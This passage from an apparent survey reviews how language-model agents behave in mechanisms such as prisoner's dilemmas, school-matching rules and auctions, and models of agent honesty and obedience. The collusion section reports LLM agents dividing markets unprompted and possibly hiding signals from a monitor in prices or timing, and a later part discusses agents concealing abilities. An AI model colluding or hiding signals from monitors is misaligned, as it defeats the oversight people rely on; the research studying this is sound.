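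Kantian agents don't always cooperate either. In *Kantian Allocations*, Roemer (2006) finds that they do so in the prisoner's dilemma only if the rewards are large enough. For example, mutual cooperation might give each player 45 and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 15 + 70p − 40p², which is highest when p is 0.875. Some defection raises the expected payoff because the players average 50 when only one defects, compared with 45 when both cooperate.

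### Agents who repay kindness

Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism design and intentions*, study agents who want to be kind to those who are kind to them. If the designer knows exactly how much each agent cares about this, all efficient rules with one outcome per state may become implementable. Without that knowledge, a rule must also insure each agent against surprises in the others' private information. In an earlier version, they show that if social preferences are commonly known, efficient voluntary trade is possible between a buyer and a seller with private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved this impossible for self-interested traders.

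Options that nobody uses can matter in such mechanisms, because refraining from harm is kind only if the agent could have done harm. According to *Efficient incentives* (2024), efficient voluntary mechanisms exist for these agents if and only if it is common knowledge that all of them repay kindness. The paper's positive result is instead for agents who may be altruistic, selfish or spiteful regardless of how others treat them. Savva and colleagues write that most positive results about social preferences, including Bierbrauer and Netzer's, concern partial implementation, so bad equilibria may remain.

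### Language models in social dilemmas

Strategic altruists cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and so do Kantian agents when the rewards are large enough and agents who value others' payoffs highly enough. A designer therefore cannot infer the kind of moral agent from cooperation alone, but would need to know it because the three kinds respond differently to a mechanism. Experiments on language models have so far mostly tested the more basic question of whether the models cooperate at all when doing so lowers their own payoff.

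Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models in repeated two-player games without giving them an explicit goal. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which the players split the proceeds of a common fund equally and each does best by contributing nothing. The researchers presented each game neutrally and in three moral settings: reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner, protecting users' privacy, and making a cleaning product without harming the environment. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, a company that violates privacy while its rival does not wins 75 per cent of new users.

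The opponents in the main experiments always cooperated or always defected. In half the conditions, a player whose payoff fell too low was eliminated from the game. The table gives average cooperation, measured as the share of cooperative choices in one game and the share of the endowment contributed in the other. It also gives payoffs, scaled from 0 (the worst the model could have earned) to 100 (the best).

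| | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral setting | Payoff, moral setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5 |
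| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5 |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings, although the payoffs gave them no additional reason to. But none cooperated consistently, and Qwen3-235B behaved almost exactly as a self-interested player would. All of them cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when low payoffs could eliminate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour depended most on its opponent. Rewording the instructions changed cooperation by only 1.8 percentage points on average in the two models the researchers checked. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

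For most models, cooperation was highest when the moral issue was honest reporting to a partner. This game is a much harder test than partial honesty, because misreporting always gave the model a higher payoff. Dutta and Sen's mechanism needs an agent to tell the truth only when lying would gain it nothing, so a model that lies for a higher payoff in this game could still be honest enough for that mechanism.

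### Training towards a chosen preference

Developers can also try to train a particular kind of agent. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They trained one to maximise its own expected payoff. They trained the other towards *homo moralis*, a model of partly Kantian preferences from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. This agent maximises

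The agent's objective is (1 − κ) times its payoff given what it expects the other player to do, plus κ times its payoff if the other player used the same strategy.

Lu and colleagues set κ to one half. Each version learned from only 400 worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. The table shows how often each kind of player cooperated in six such games, compared with people in an earlier experiment:

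| | Moving first | Moving second, after cooperation | Moving second, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Trained towards self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained towards *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated at about the same rate whatever the payoffs. The cooperation of the version trained towards *homo moralis* depended more on the payoffs. After the other player cooperated, it cooperated every time in five of the games, but only 32 per cent of the time in the sixth. That game had the payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 from the earlier example, in which Kantian reasoning does not lead to full cooperation. Describing the desired preferences in a prompt, without fine-tuning, did not make GPT-4o respond to the payoffs in this way.

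The new preferences carried over imperfectly to other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and if the other rejects it, both get 10. Both a self-interested agent and a Kantian one should therefore accept an offer of 15 points. The self-interested version always refused it, and the *homo moralis* version accepted it 2 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from each agent's choices, and found 0.41 for the version trained with κ at 0.5 and 0.17 for the version trained with κ at zero.

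Pairs of agents also set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93. When told to protect long-run profit, all the agents priced above the competitive level, with the original GPT-4o highest and the *homo moralis* agents lowest. When instructed to explore and told that undercutting a rival increases sales, the *homo moralis* agents often priced slightly below the competitive level.

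Low prices are good for customers, but the trained preference implies higher ones. A seller with this preference considers what would happen if both sellers charged its price, which leads it towards a high price. "Everyone" in the Kantian formula means only the players, so the formula gives no weight to customers. With the demand function in this experiment, two agents with κ at one half would each charge about 1.71 in a single round. The agents may have learned behaviour that resembles morality instead of learning the formula, and a designer who relied on the formula would have predicted the wrong prices.

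In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on moral theories instead of games. They used dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which action each theory supports. For the soldier's dilemma, it judged that utilitarianism favours killing, while deontology (an ethics of duties) and virtue ethics favour refusing. The researchers kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, trained on 119 and tested on 50 others. Qwen3-4B earned 3 points for choosing the action its assigned theory supports, lost 1 for choosing the other, and could earn up to 2 more for using the theory's vocabulary.

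| Theory the model was trained on | Alignment with that theory before training | Best alignment during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores compare the model's agreement with the three theories and add up to one, so 0.964 does not mean that it chose the utilitarian action in 96 per cent of dilemmas. The researchers also picked the best score on the test dilemmas from each training run, which makes the results look better than they are. The score for deontological training peaked halfway through and then fell, and training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, perhaps because the model already favoured virtue ethics.

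The utilitarian result shows that a few hundred points of reward can shift a small model's stated moral choices on new dilemmas. But no other agent reacts to those choices, and the model gains nothing by departing from the moral theory it was trained on. Lu and colleagues' pricing agents had to consider a rival and their own profit, and their behaviour was much harder to predict from their training.

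## Whether language-model agents play as predicted: matching markets and auctions

Lu and colleagues' pricing agents departed from the formula behind their training. The results on implementation face the same risk, because knowing which outcomes are equilibria helps a designer only if the agents reach one. Mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy are the easiest to test, since an agent can find its best move without predicting anyone else's. In 2026, several groups tested language models in such mechanisms.

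### Matching without prices

Matching mechanisms assign people to places, such as students to schools, without using money. In the best known, *deferred acceptance*, each student first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school may drop an applicant it is holding when one it ranks higher applies. The provisional places become final once the rejections stop.

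Suppose three schools have one place each:

| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Ranking of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 3 |

School a keeps student 3 and rejects student 2, who then displaces student 1 at school b. Student 1 displaces student 3 at school a, and student 3 ends up at school c. The result is stable because no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned match. No student can gain by submitting a false ranking, either. But students 1 and 2 would both like to swap places. Student 3 could object, because school a ranks student 3 above student 2. Stability rules out assignments that are open to such objections, which sometimes leaves students worse off.

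Other mechanisms strike the balance differently:

- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** looks for students like student 3, whose temporary place at school a set off rejections and did them no good. It removes that school from their list and runs the procedure again, so students 1 and 2 get their first choices. Lying sometimes pays.
- **Top trading cycles** lets students trade their priorities at schools, which also produces the swap. Honesty is a dominant strategy.
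- **Random serial dictatorship** lets students choose in a random order. Honesty is again dominant.
- **The Boston mechanism** makes every acceptance final at once. If everyone is honest, student 2 loses school a to student 3, finds school b full and ends up at school c. Student 2 could have had school b by falsely ranking it first.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 (with its extra reasoning switched off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. They ran each combination of model, mechanism, preferences and setting 100 times.

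| | Is honesty dominant? | Honest rankings, language models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

*The figures for people come from earlier experiments. The first two rows for language models cover only the preferences under which lying can pay in the efficiency-adjusted version.*

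The models were more honest than people in the first three mechanisms but far less honest under the Boston mechanism, where lying can help and often got the liar a better partner. Lies in the efficiency-adjusted version often backfired, so the models may have misunderstood its rules or reasoned too cleverly about them. The results for top trading cycles do not fit the theory well, since Gemini often lied there although it could not gain by it.

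Agents also did better under mechanisms than when left to negotiate. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86 per cent of the time in every condition. When the researchers paired agents at random to talk, the matching was never stable more than 60 per cent of the time. Agents who could choose whom to approach did better, and under one set of preferences they reached an efficient matching in 88 per cent of runs.

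The wording of the instructions affected the results even though the rules stayed the same. Outcomes were efficient 60 per cent of the time when the instructions described job seekers and companies, compared with 67 per cent when they described schools or nurseries. Agents were also less honest in the job market, and most of the difference came from GPT-5.2.

The models may behave this well partly because they recall known mechanisms. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models' reasoning sometimes named a mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. They suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that later models can learn them. Until then, a designer with an unfamiliar mechanism, such as one of Maskin's, has less reason to expect agents to play as the theory predicts.

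### The same auction in different words

Older models play second-price auctions badly, even though these auctions are as familiar as deferred acceptance. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave three bidders private values between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy, as in Mihara's auction for the child.

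The researchers compared sealed-bid auctions with rising-price auctions, where each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Both formats produce the same winner and price if everyone plays well.

| | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

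The rising price makes honesty *obviously* dominant, which the economist Shengwu Li defined to mean that whenever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing. While the price is below 30, a bidder who values the item at 30 gets zero by leaving and can do no worse by staying, since they can still leave later without a loss. Honesty is not obviously dominant with sealed bids, because the worst result of bidding 30 is losing the auction, while the best result of bidding 25 is winning for almost nothing. To see that 30 is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

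Changing the format is not always possible, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the instructions. They measured how far bids were from values in the auction and, in deferred acceptance, the share of school pairs that the models ranked in the wrong order.

| Added to the instructions | Auction error | Deferred acceptance error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
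| What can happen after each choice | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| A prompt to predict what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| A prompt to consider what others expect | $3.87 | 9.1% |

*The auction errors in the last two rows compare with a baseline of $3.16.*

For deferred acceptance, the safety text said that a rejection only redirects a student and never removes them from consideration. Two sentences of this kind almost eliminated the errors. Prompts to think about opponents mostly made play worse, presumably because they led the models to look for a strategy where none was needed. The auction results are less certain because several lose statistical significance in a check that treats the four models as only four observations.

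Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan, which they followed closely. When a plan included a bid amount, the actual bid differed from it by less than a dollar on average. But the plans did not show whether a change to the instructions had helped. Bids improved when the auction's instructions included safety text stating that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, but none of the 600 plans the models wrote under that instruction repeated the point. A designer testing new wording should therefore check the bids as well as the plans.

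Newer models bid almost exactly their values under the usual description of the auction, but some made large errors when the wording changed. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at first bid within three cents of their values on average. The researchers then described the same auction as one with a "price to win", equal to the highest rival bid. The average error rose to $8.7 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change for the two GPT-5 models. Many of Sonnet 5's plans derived the strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. In that auction, each of three bidders should offer two-thirds of their value, so a bidder with a value of 30 should offer 20. Implementation theory cannot account for this error, because it treats two descriptions of the same rules as one mechanism.

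### Right outcomes from wrong bids

A designer who checks only the outcomes can miss dishonest play. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction for one item, which is equivalent to a second-price auction, with bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each took part in 30 auctions. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90, but Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and matched the bidder's true value only once.

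Llama 3.1's errors did not change the result because the values were so far apart. If the others bid honestly, any bid above 65 leads to the same result. If a rival had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have given it to the wrong bidder.

The same two models also divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. An equal split gives each agent 150. If each takes all of the good it prefers, both get 200. Agreements averaged between 75 and 84 per cent of the maximum total, depending on the format. An equal split achieves 75 per cent, so the agents missed most of the possible gain over it, although they could have achieved that gain without making either agent worse off.

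In a harder division problem, three agents had to agree unanimously on who would do which of five tasks, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao report that a coding fault gave every condition the same strict message format, and they kept no transcripts. That format may explain the failures better than any fairness preferences the models have.

### Learning to reach the equilibrium

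Agents who cannot work out an equilibrium might still learn one by playing repeatedly. Simple learning rules lead most naturally to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal may coordinate the agents and no agent gains by departing from its part in the coordinated play. In the earlier game about message formats, suppose both parties see a coin toss and choose language on heads and structure on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each averages 4. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who must make all correlated equilibria acceptable has more to rule out than one who considers only Nash equilibria.

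Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if every agent follows a rule called *regret matching*, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Each agent looks back at the rounds in which it sent its current message and calculates how much better another message would have done. The greater this regret, the more likely the agent is to switch. The agents do not need to know one another's preferences. Their play may never settle on one equilibrium, but this is harmless if every equilibrium in the set gives the designer an acceptable outcome.

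*Correlated equilibrium implementation* shows that if agents all know the state and the designer can use payments, a rule with one outcome per state is implementable in correlated equilibrium if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. As before, if the state changes but the old outcome falls in nobody's ranking, nobody gains a new reason to deviate. The old play, with the same signals, is still an equilibrium, so the rule must still choose the old outcome.

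To prove the converse, the paper builds a mechanism with no contest over numbers. Agents report one another's preferences twice. One report proposes an outcome, and the other can challenge a proposal by showing that some agent is a whistle-blower. An agent whose proposal is challenged pays a large fine. In equilibrium, nobody challenges a proposal and nobody pays the fine.

The paper simulates a sale in which the buyer values a good at 12 or 20 and the seller's cost is 2 or 8. The designer wants a price of 6 when the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and a price of 10 otherwise. Suppose the value is 12 and the cost is 8, but the agents claim that the cost is 2. The seller would lose 2 by selling at 6. It can challenge by asking to sell half a unit for 3 instead, which loses only 1. A seller whose cost really was 2 would gain 4 from the full sale and only 2 from the half, so it would not challenge.

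Two agents using regret matching learned to report the truth in about 200 rounds, compared with 2,500 or more under an earlier mechanism designed for Nash equilibrium. However, the simulation covers only one of the four states, and the designer's goal is not monotonic across them. If the seller's cost falls from 8 to 2 while the buyer's value stays at 12, the price should drop from 10 to 6. But a full sale at 10 has not fallen in either party's ranking, so no mechanism can make the price drop.

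Learning also has drawbacks that the equilibrium does not capture. The agents pay fines and trade on the wrong terms while they learn, and the state has to stay the same throughout. The 200 practice rounds do not help with a decision that is made only once, such as who gets a child.

### Collusion

Repeated play also gives agents time to learn that they can do better by colluding. Regret matching rules this out by assumption, since each agent considers only changes to its own messages. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents told to protect long-run profit kept prices above the competitive level for 300 rounds. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe other market experiments in which language-model agents divided up the goods between them without being told to collude. They add that agents may be able to hide signals from a monitor in prices, timing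 or product descriptions.

Nash equilibrium does not protect against agents who change their strategies together. Take the committee in which agent 1 ranks the options c, a, b, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. The king-maker rule accepts a and b. Suppose all three truthfully agree on a in Maskin's general mechanism. Agents 1 and 3 prefer c to a, so they jointly announce c and a false state in which agent 3 ranks c first. Agent 2 now looks like a lone dissenter, and the designer adopts c.

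This agreement is unstable if the committee meets only once, because agent 3 could betray agent 1 by starting the numbers game and asking for b. If the committee meets every week, the prospect of losing agent 1's cooperation may deter agent 3 from doing this.

Some collusion does not need that. In the auction with values of 90, 65 and 40, the second bidder can cut the price from 65 to 40 by bidding 40. Nobody gains by breaking the arrangement, since the second bidder would have to pay 90 to win an item it values at 65. The low bid is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium, and the winner can share the saving of 25. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so total value is unchanged, but a designer who planned to spend the revenue on the worst-off has less to spend.

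### Honesty and obedience

So far the designer has known what agents can do and, usually, which preferences are possible. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their framework, an agent's *type* includes its preferences, the actions available to it, what it can find out and what it believes. The agent reports its type, receives a recommendation and then acts. The designer needs agents to report truthfully (*honesty*) and follow the recommendation (*obedience*), and must also deter them from lying and then disobeying.

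Agents can hide abilities they have but cannot fake ones they lack. Given this asymmetry, the researchers prove a *revelation principle*: any outcome that some mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which agents report honestly and follow instructions. The designer therefore needs to search only among mechanisms where agents do both.

Consider obedience on its own. An agent can see whether a situation calls for caution or boldness, and the designer cannot. The agent is biased towards boldness:

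| | Payoff when caution is right | Payoff when boldness is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious action | −4 | −9 |
| Bold action | −1 | −4 |

Without rewards, the agent always acts boldly. If the designer adds a reward of 4 for caution, caution is worth 0 and boldness −1 in the first situation, and caution is worth −5 and boldness −4 in the second. The agent now takes the right action in both. This is possible because its original payoffs from the two right actions total −8, more than the −10 from the two wrong ones. If the wrong actions had the higher total, no reward for actions could work, since any reward for caution or boldness adds equally to both totals. So the designer can correct a strong bias if the agent's preferences still shift in the right direction when the facts change. The general condition applies the same test to every cycle of situations.

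Now suppose the agent may instead be unbiased, with a payoff of 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one. The designer wants to pay the 4 only to biased agents. But if both situations are equally likely, an unbiased agent would gain 3.5 on average by claiming to be biased and always acting cautiously. A flat payment of 3.5 to agents who report no bias would stop this, but a biased agent would then claim to be unbiased, take the payment and act boldly every time. No rewards based only on the report and the action get both types to take the right action.

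In Bergemann and colleagues' model of concealed ability, tests of ability can separate the types when more capable agents are also less biased, and the designer then does as well as if it knew each agent's type. When more capable agents are more biased, the tests don't help, and the designer can only offer every agent the same set of permitted actions.

### Scoring agents on their peers

With several agents, the designer can use what each believes about the others. Suppose an unbiased agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its peer is unbiased, while a biased agent puts the chance at 40 per cent. The designer treats an agent's report about itself as a forecast of its peer's report. If the forecast probability of "unbiased" is p, the agent scores 1 − (1 − p)² when the peer reports "unbiased" and 1 − p² when it does not. These are the expected scores if the peer is honest:

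| | Reports "unbiased" | Reports "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased agent | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Biased agent | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Honesty is worth 0.16 more than lying to either type. If the designer multiplies the scores by 30, this advantage rises to 4.8, which outweighs the 3.5 that an unbiased agent could gain by lying. The designer can then pay the 4 for caution only to biased agents, and both types do the right thing.

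Bergemann and colleagues use this idea to show that any outcome can be an equilibrium when different types hold different beliefs about one another. Once scoring has made the reports honest, the designer knows what each agent wants and sets rewards that cancel its private interest in disobeying. The argument works only if rewards have no upper limit, because the temptation to lie may be large and the difference in beliefs small. If the two types' forecasts were 80 and 79 per cent, honesty would raise an agent's expected score by only 0.0001, and the designer would have to multiply the scores by more than 35,000. If the forecasts were the same, no multiple would be enough. Paying such large rewards in money would be ruinous, but the designer can freely scale up rewards that are only numbers, provided that the agents care about them.

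The designer must also know which beliefs go with which type, and the agents must have those beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about what others believe, and offer the result as a benchmark. The auction experiments also give reason for caution, because prompting models to think about others' expectations did not help them play well.

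The most important limitation is that this is partial implementation, meaning the desired equilibrium need not be the only one. If one agent always reports "biased", the other expects a score of 0.84 for reporting "biased" and 0.36 for reporting "unbiased". Both agents always reporting "biased" is therefore also an equilibrium, in which unbiased agents are rewarded for caution when they should be bold. Larger scores strengthen the incentive to stay in it. The researchers leave full implementation to future work and note that it could deter collusion.

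One of their other examples does achieve uniqueness. A weak monitor can see how a stronger agent is biased and chooses its rewards from a menu. The designer can write the menu so that the monitor has only one best choice, and the stronger agent then has only one best action, the one the human wants. This works whatever the monitor's own bias.

Peer scoring removes some of the earlier limits on implementing moral goals. Roberts' theorem rules out maximin when honesty has to be a dominant strategy, but peer scoring only requires honesty to be best when others are honest. A designer could even distinguish two states in which everyone ranks the outcomes identically, if the agents' beliefs about one another differed between them. The designer still can't elicit a fact that changes neither preferences nor beliefs, and the size of one agent's welfare compared with another's may well be such a fact.

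The method would work equally well for a bad goal, because nothing in it depends on what the designer wants. Bergemann and colleagues also judge outcomes only by the human's payoff. If the agents had welfare of their own and large penalties made them worse off, a utilitarian designer would have to count that harm.
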